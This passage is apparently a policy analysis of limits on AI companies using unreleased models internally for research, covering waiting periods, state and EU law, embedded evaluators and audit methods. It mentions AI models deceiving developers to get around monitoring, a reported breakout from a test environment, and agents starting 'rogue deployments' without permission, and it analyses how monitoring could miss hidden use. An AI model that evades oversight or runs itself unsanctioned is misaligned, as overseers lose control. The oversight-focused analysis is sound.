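Anthropic could close most of the gap more simply by stating that the ban applies to every checkpoint of a covered model from the start of training until 14 days after training ends. This would be stricter than annawang's scheme during a long training run, since researchers could not use any version until the run was over. Anthropic would also have to define when training ends, because companies often keep training a model after staff or customers have access to it.

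### Competitors that don't wait

Anthropic's rule doesn't bind OpenAI, Google DeepMind or anyone else. A company that waits alone falls behind by however much the wait slows its research, and Reuters interprets the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended as a sign of pressure from competitors and investors.

The strength of this excuse depends on how much each new model speeds up research. If each one makes research 1.2 times as fast, a company that waits 60 days each time falls 60 days behind over six generations. That would be painful in such a close race, but the gap would grow gradually. A 30-day wait would leave the company half as far behind, so Anthropic could probably have offered more than 14 days without quickly losing its place.

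If each generation doubled the speed of research, a 60-day wait would put the company 180 days behind over the same six generations. A voluntary wait is therefore hardest to keep when AI is accelerating research the most, which is also when waiting would do the most good. This is a strong reason to make the wait a legal requirement, as Amodei proposes.

Häggström argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whether or not its competitors do the same. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", the position that companies should stop without waiting for one another. Amodei responds that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that AI can be built safely.

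A US law would put American companies on equal terms but would not cover Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project estimates China is about four to eight months behind the US in raw capability. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if US development halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. The US could therefore slow down for a while and speed up again if China came close. Lifland doubts this would be enough and thinks the US would probably need an agreement with China.

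No other leading developer appears to have adopted a waiting period by early December. OpenAI has instead proposed limits based on how far AI exceeds human abilities. According to Constantin, the day before Amodei published his essay, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

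## What laws require for models used only inside a company

California and New York have laws that mention internal use of models, and the European Union's AI Act may cover some of it. The two state laws also require large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a voluntary pledge in a framework can become a legal duty. None of these laws limits how much AI research a company may do with an unreleased model, so Amodei's proposed speed limit would need a new law.

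### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a model can qualify even if the company never releases it. Most of the duties apply to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

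California's SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not count as deployment. It can count under the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Stix and colleagues, writing before SB 53 passed, found that some enacted or proposed definitions of deployment explicitly included internal use. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report about a model only when it deploys the model, so a developer would never have to publish one for a model it used only internally.

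SB 53 instead covers internal use through three separate duties for large developers:

- The framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.
- The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to use a model "extensively internally".
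- The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) interprets the second duty as requiring a company to explain, before extensive internal use, why it believes its safeguards are adequate. The law's wording is looser, because it requires a company to describe its review process but doesn't define "extensively" or specify how safe a model must be. According to an official analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill also sets no particular standards for what companies disclose.

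The public won't see the summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law and restricts them to officials with a specific need to know. The state could therefore learn about an unreleased model's risks months before anyone else outside the company, or be the only outsider that ever learns about them.

#### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

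Speeding up AI research is not on this list, so a company whose model doubled the pace of its research could conclude that the model posed no catastrophic risk as long as it obeyed its users. However, the law covers a model whose use contributes to an incident involving "a frontier model", which need not be the same model. If researchers used Model A to build Model B, and B was likely to escape their control, the risk from B could count as a risk of using A. But the risk would have to be foreseeable, and it is hard to foresee how a model that doesn't exist yet will behave.

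The law also defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Most qualifying incidents involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Companies must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it and say whether it was associated with internal use.

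OpenAI's July breach of Hugging Face might not have qualified. It caused no known deaths or injuries, so the state would have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI, and breaking out of a test environment isn't necessarily deception.

#### When a pledge becomes a duty

Only California's attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its own framework. The penalty depends on how severe the violation is, up to $1 million per violation.

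A company's framework might say that staff will not use a model for AI research until a committee has approved a safety case. If researchers start early, the company has broken the law even if nothing goes wrong. But the $1 million penalty is small. It would cover one day of AI use for about 420 researchers at $2,400 each, the amount OpenAI's median researcher used per day in October. A company in a close race might accept that cost, though a public lawsuit could do more damage than the penalty. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so a long breach might cost much more than a short one.

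SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This rule could affect pledges that are not in a developer's framework. Anthropic announced its 14-day wait in an essay, so ending the wait early would not necessarily breach its framework. But if the company falsely told the public it was still waiting, the attorney general could argue that it had misled people about how it manages catastrophic risk.

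The state would probably need an employee to reveal such a breach. SB 53 protects staff responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general. A researcher who uses the new model to write training code would probably not be in this group and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower protections.

### New York's RAISE Act

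New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final version on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of SB 53's language, including the narrow definition of "deploy", the duties on internal use and the requirement that developers follow their own frameworks, but gives the state somewhat more power.

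| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule set by the developer | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the state office accepts |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred |
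| Maximum penalty for breaking one's own framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the summaries and may share them with other government bodies. Wiley notes that the office can also write rules, including additional reporting requirements. The office could perhaps use this power to ask how much of a company's AI research its unreleased models do. SB 53 doesn't clearly require companies to report this, and reporting it would not by itself restrict the research.

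One rule in the RAISE Act can stop a company from using a model internally. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. But the statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, so a company can satisfy the rule without showing that any model is safe.

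The act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A public model will almost always meet this condition because it has customers there. An unreleased model might not meet it if all the staff and computers involved were in other states. If even one team in a New York office used the model, the state could argue that the company was operating it partly in New York.

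### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is mainly a product law. Its duties for general-purpose models, the broad category that includes Claude and GPT, apply to companies that place those models on the EU market. The act excludes research, testing and development before that point. It therefore probably does not cover a model that a company trains separately, uses only for its own research and never offers to customers.

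A company that does release one of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale harm to public safety. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes European Commission guidelines under which a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pre-training run. The developer must assess risk continuously throughout that lifecycle. Later versions that the developer builds from the same run count as the same model.

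Suppose a company starts pre-training a model in January, gives it to its researchers in April and releases it in September. Under the guidelines, the company should assess the model's risks from January onward, including the five months when only staff use it. A research version kept internal could also count as part of the released model if both came from the same pre-training run.

But if the company decided in August not to release any version, it could argue that the duties never applied because it had placed nothing on the market. Coverage would then depend on a decision the company made after months of internal use. The guidelines work reasonably well for a company that plans a release, but they leave out one that plans to keep its best models for itself.

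#### The dispute over purely internal use

Part of the disagreement concerns recital 97, a passage in the act's introduction. Under this recital, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

A regulator could argue that using a model for AI research fails the first condition, because a model that writes much of the code for a company's next commercial model is essential to that product. The regulator could also argue that a model able to cause a catastrophe affects people's rights even if only staff use it.

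The company could reply that a recital helps to interpret a law but can't create duties that its articles don't contain. The articles refer to placing a model on the market and exclude research and development before that point, which seems to include work on the next model. The company's argument is probably stronger when a model stays entirely internal. The regulator's argument is more persuasive if the company already sells another version of the same model.

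#### What the Code of Practice adds

Companies can use the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. METR's example framework, based mainly on the code's safety chapter, illustrates how a developer might apply the code. The developer would run quick tests whenever effective compute doubled, after each stage of post-training, before more teams got access, and before the model ran significant internal operations. METR chose these points as examples, so another company could choose fewer.

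The company has until it places the model on the market to finish the full risk assessment and a report to the EU's AI Office on the model's risks and safeguards. In the example above, it could finish both in September, after its researchers had used the model since April. Google DeepMind's framework also doesn't require a full risk assessment before internal use.

Under METR's example, the company would develop, release or use a model only if it judged the risk acceptable, which could stop internal use. As at xAI, the company would decide what counts as acceptable. The example also lists automating AI research among the capabilities to consider, so it comes closer to covering research acceleration than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does.

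The EU's penalties are much larger than those in the two states. The Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €600 million. Fines this large give developers a strong reason to comply where the act applies, but also a reason to argue that the act does not cover purely internal models.

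### The limits of enforcing a company's own framework

SB 53 and the RAISE Act can require a company to follow its framework, but the company decides what to promise in it, so the same law can restrict one company more than another. For example, Google DeepMind and xAI could each have a model that doubled the speed of their AI research. If the state treated each company's current framework as its official one, Google's researchers would need an approved safety case before using their model to automate research, provided the model had crossed a threshold in Google's framework. xAI has no threshold for AI research, so its researchers could start immediately unless the company found some other unacceptable risk.

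Legally enforcing companies' own frameworks can discourage clear promises, because a careful company that writes precise rules takes on more legal risk than one that writes vague ones. If a framework bans a specific use until a specific test is done, a prosecutor can check whether the company broke the rule. It is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to proceed only when risk is "acceptable".

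A company can also leave a pledge out of its official framework. OpenAI left out its halt clause, its best-known pause pledge, so the attorney general may be unable to enforce it.

Both state laws also allow a company to rewrite its framework. It must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. For example, if a company's framework requires outside testing before broad internal use and a new model is ready on March 1, the company could delete the requirement that day, give the model to all its researchers on March 2 and publish the change on March 31. The new version clearly applies after those 30 days, but the laws don't specify whether the old version still binds the company during them, so the attorney general might have a case.

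SB 53 can make it harder for a company to abandon a pledge secretly, but it does not prevent open changes like Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause. The law was already in force when Anthropic made that change in February 2026, but it would not have blocked it, because the company published its new policy together with its reasons.

There is still a case for this approach, because companies can update their frameworks faster than lawmakers can amend a statute. A legislature that set detailed thresholds in 2025 could easily have chosen tests on which models scored near the maximum by 2026. Mandatory publication also lets critics compare each version of a framework with the last. The California Legislature said it aimed to create more transparency, and acknowledged that safety would also depend on developers taking due care.

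Laws in other industries can set standards before a product goes on sale. Stix and colleagues reviewed rules for dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, and found that these rules often limit access and use inside the organisations that handle them. A similar AI law could set a minimum standard for internal use that companies could not remove, while letting them choose and change the procedures they use to meet it.

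### Federal proposals in the United States

Congress has not passed such a law, and some federal proposals could weaken the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte that would override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

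If Congress overrode the state duties on internal use without replacing them, companies would have fewer obligations. A power to block releases would not replace those duties, since a company's researchers could keep using a model whose release was blocked. A duty of care might, but only if it covered how companies use their own models.

The White House's Accord on Super Intelligence is non-binding. Amodei describes it as advocating industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. Such evaluators could notice that researchers were using a dangerous model, but the accord would not require a company to let them in or to stop using the model.

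#### Anthropic's proposals

Amodei has been asking for binding rules since at least June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted the government to go beyond President Trump's executive order on AI and require testing for several risks, including automated AI research.

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model under the bill only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This test would be difficult to apply to research acceleration, because a model that halves the time needed to build its successor may be dangerous for what the successor could do a year later, which is hard to present as imminent. The draft would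 also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

The five principles in Amodei's November essay go considerably further. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them as applying only to companies at or near the frontier:

| Principle | What it would require | Effect on internal research use |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Companies would have to assess a model before or as researchers started using it, but an assessment alone would not stop them |
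| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block releases and internal training | Researchers might still be able to use a model whose training had stopped |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors inside companies, on the model of bank supervisors | Assessors could see internal use, but would need separate powers to stop it |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days at first before a much stronger model may improve future ones | Directly delays AI research with the new model |
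| Pacing the frontier | Thresholds that block training or deployment if safety and security have not kept up | Could stop internal use, depending on how the law defines deployment |

The effect of the fifth principle could depend on how Congress defines deployment. If Congress copied California's definition, a threshold could block a model's release and further training but still let staff use the latest checkpoint. A sentence extending the threshold to internal use would prevent this.

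Anthropic's position on state laws also seems to have changed between October and November. Amodei now wants federal law to set minimum standards and let states keep or add stricter rules, whereas the leaked draft would have overridden some state rules. His principles are still an outline, so they don't specify who would decide that a model is too dangerous for researchers to use, or what evidence they would need.

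#### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill in September 2026. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

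This bill would avoid the loophole for unreleased models, because its ban on certain types of system would apply whether or not a company released them. Its effect on ordinary internal use is less certain. A pause in development would stop companies from training new frontier models, but researchers might still be allowed to use existing models without the banned traits to improve algorithms and plan the next training run.

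In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would address internal use more directly, but lawmakers would have to decide how much human involvement AI research needs to be legal. Banning only research without any human involvement would let companies keep doing nearly everything they do today, while banning any use of AI to build better AI would force Anthropic to stop using Claude for most of its code.

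*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both the House and the Senate in January, which improves the prospects for regulation. But Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers, so a limit on internal research would probably need substantial Republican support.

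## How outsiders could check that internal use has stopped

A limit on internal use, whether voluntary or legal, needs someone who can tell whether the company is keeping to it. Anyone can check a promise not to release a model, because a release is announced and customers can run the model, so the public would know the same day if Anthropic ended its pause on new releases early. But outsiders would see no difference if its researchers started using a new model on day 3 of the 14-day wait.

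To confirm that a company isn't using a model for AI research, an outsider would have to know:

- which models and checkpoints exist
- which people and automated systems can run them
- what tasks they perform
- how much computing power they use

The tasks are the hardest to check, because the same work can serve research or a product. Records of computing power use are a useful check on the others, since a model can't run without chips. If a company can't explain what some of its chips were doing, those chips may have been running a model it didn't disclose.

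Stix and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's finding that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". They recommend that companies write a system card before staff start using a highly advanced model, and share it with selected employees and government agencies. They also want written rules on who may use such a model and under what conditions. An evaluator could learn from these documents which models exist and who is supposed to have access, but not how people used them.

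### What company reports can establish

A company's report puts its claims on the record, which matters in places like California, where false statements are illegal. But readers can't tell from the report what the company left out. METR, for example, used unpublished material to question how Anthropic had presented its February staff survey and its August estimate of research acceleration.

Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers can form their own views and judge the investigators' work. For a waiting period, readers would learn more from counts of the people who had access, the sessions they ran, and those an evaluator had read than from the statement "we observed the wait."

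### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

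*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. This is stronger protection than METR had when it reviewed the February risk report. But Anthropic can still redact non-public information, and its examples of commercially sensitive information include computing and training data. To check a waiting period, an evaluator would need both. METR may disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information, so the public might get a clear verdict but little of the evidence behind it.

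METR's assessment of research acceleration, most of which took place before the October announcement, shows some of what evaluators can learn. According to Brinsa, METR worked from records and interviews, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models and didn't need to, because records are better evidence of how staff used them. The assessment's dates for when most employees got each model would help an evaluator check whether a developer had waited before using a model internally, but they leave out earlier use by a small research team.

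Evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given METR free access to models. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the need for good relationships affected some of its judgments. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. A broken waiting period would be highly relevant, but an evaluator that could lose its access might still want unusually strong proof before reporting one.

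### OpenAI's narrower terms

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the program in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

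Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, although Transluce can report which requests OpenAI declined.

None of the four assessments is designed to check whether researchers have stopped using a model. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse the internals of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a four-month project by six people, comes closest because it includes internal use, but Apollo will investigate whether models tried to subvert human control, not whether staff used them for research. Apollo's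 head of research has since complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

OpenAI's limits on publication would be a bigger obstacle. Transluce may not publish results about models available only internally. If OpenAI promised to wait and Transluce saw researchers break that promise with an unreleased model, Transluce could tell a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives its full findings, but it probably couldn't tell the public. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

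Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but makes less sense for a breach of a waiting period, which the company can't undo.

### Other developers

Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in METR's pilot in early 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and information about how it used and monitored AI. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could withdraw without METR telling the public.

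The pilot shows that Google and Meta will accept some outside scrutiny of internal models, but a month-long assessment is not the same as having evaluators on site. It is unclear whether Google, Meta, xAI, Amazon or the leading Chinese developers would accept embedded evaluators.

### Checkpoint registers and compute records

Under annawang's proposal, an auditor would hold a register of checkpoints, each identified by its hash. The register would be more useful if the software that runs the company's models also recorded the hash of every model it loaded. An evaluator could then compare the two lists and ask about any model missing from the register.

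But a company might compress a model so that it takes less compute to run, or train it a little further for a particular job, and the new version would not match the original hash. The evaluator would need a record of which model each version came from. Even then, the comparison would miss a checkpoint that the company never registered and ran on machines that didn't keep these records.

Compute records can help find such machines. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which provide 33.6 million chip-hours over 14 days. If its job logs account for 99.5% of those hours, the missing 0.5% is 168,000 chip-hours, or 500 chips running day and night. Faulty equipment or incomplete logs could explain the gap, but 500 chips could also run many research agents.

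Even complete logs wouldn't show what the work was for. A job labelled "code generation" could be for a customer product or the next training run.

### Reports from staff

Employees can often explain activity that is unclear from the logs. For example, a researcher knows whether a new model wrote the team's training code. One credible report with supporting documents could prove a breach.

Existing channels for reporting violations have gaps. Anthropic lets employees anonymously report violations of its scaling policy, but the 14-day wait isn't part of that policy. California's special protections for AI whistleblowers cover only some staff. Embedded evaluators could be another source of information, but the rule on employee discussions at OpenAI might keep Apollo from publishing what it heard.

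Silence from staff is much weaker evidence of compliance than a report is of a breach. Employees may say nothing because they fear for their jobs or don't know what another team is doing. As agents take over more of the research, fewer people will see each project closely enough to notice a breach.

### Checking a 14-day promise

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims by developers. A claim that a developer observed a waiting period suits this approach better than a broad claim that a model is safe, because it concerns what people did on particular dates.

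Suppose a company finishes training Model X at the end of February and promises that nobody will use it for AI research from March 1 to March 14. An evaluator would need the following records.

| Record | What the evaluator could learn | What could remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Training logs and a list of checkpoints | When training ended and which versions of X exist | Whether later fine-tuning counts as training |
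| Access permissions, including every change | Which people and automated systems could run X | Whether they ran it |
| Usage logs | Which accounts ran X, when and how much | What the work was for |
| Prompts, outputs and agents' actions | What X worked on | The purpose of ambiguous tasks |
| The history of code and datasets | Whether X's work went into the next model | Which ideas people got from X and reused without recording it |
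| Accounts of all computing power | Whether the usage logs are complete | What any unexplained chips were doing |
| A list of exempt projects | Who approved work as product or safety work | Whether they classified it correctly |

Nobody could read every session, so the evaluator would have to sample them. Suppose staff run a million sessions with X during the wait, and 1,000 of them involve forbidden research. A random sample of 3,000 sessions would have a 95% chance of including at least one of these (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). If only 100 sessions broke the rule, the chance would fall to 26%. The evaluator could improve these odds by sampling more sessions from research teams, but would still have to recognise forbidden research when reading it.

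The evaluator would also need to get the records in time. METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic took eleven weeks, much longer than the wait. If the company deleted its usage logs after 30 days, an evaluator who arrived in mid-April would find none from the waiting period. With continuous access, the evaluator might notice a breach on March 3, while the company could still stop it.

### How an honest company could still be unsure

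Suppose the company's engineers all use the same coding assistant, and the company switches it to Model X on March 2 to help the product teams. Researchers who open the assistant that morning may not notice the change. To prevent this, the company could keep research accounts on the old model, but some engineers work on both products and research.

Shared code is a harder case. Suppose that on March 5, a product engineer asks X to speed up the software that runs the company's models, so that customers get faster answers. The research team uses the same software for reinforcement learning, so its experiments run faster the next day. The engineer had a legitimate purpose and no researcher used X, but X still helped build the next model. Anthropic's rule, which concerns the aim of the research, might allow this. Even with perfect records, an evaluator would have to ask the company whether its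 promise covered this use.

Automated systems could also break the rule without anyone intending it. A program that grades answers during another model's training might be set to use the newest model available, and so switch to X as soon as X appears. The company also might not know about all the agents it is running. METR concluded that internal agents in early 2026 could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission.

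If the company released X to customers during the wait, staff could use it through ordinary customer accounts. Those sessions might not appear in the company's records of internal use, so the evaluator would have to check the customer logs too.

A stricter rule would be easier to check. If only a named team of safety testers could run X until March 15, an evaluator could treat any other use as a breach without working out its purpose. But the company would lose two weeks of product work and most alignment research with X.

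The company could instead let product teams use X but block X's access to research code and data until the wait ended. It would also have to keep any changes X made to shared software out of the research systems until then. The evaluator could check both restrictions by inspecting access permissions and the code history, but the restrictions wouldn't stop a researcher from reusing an idea that came from X.
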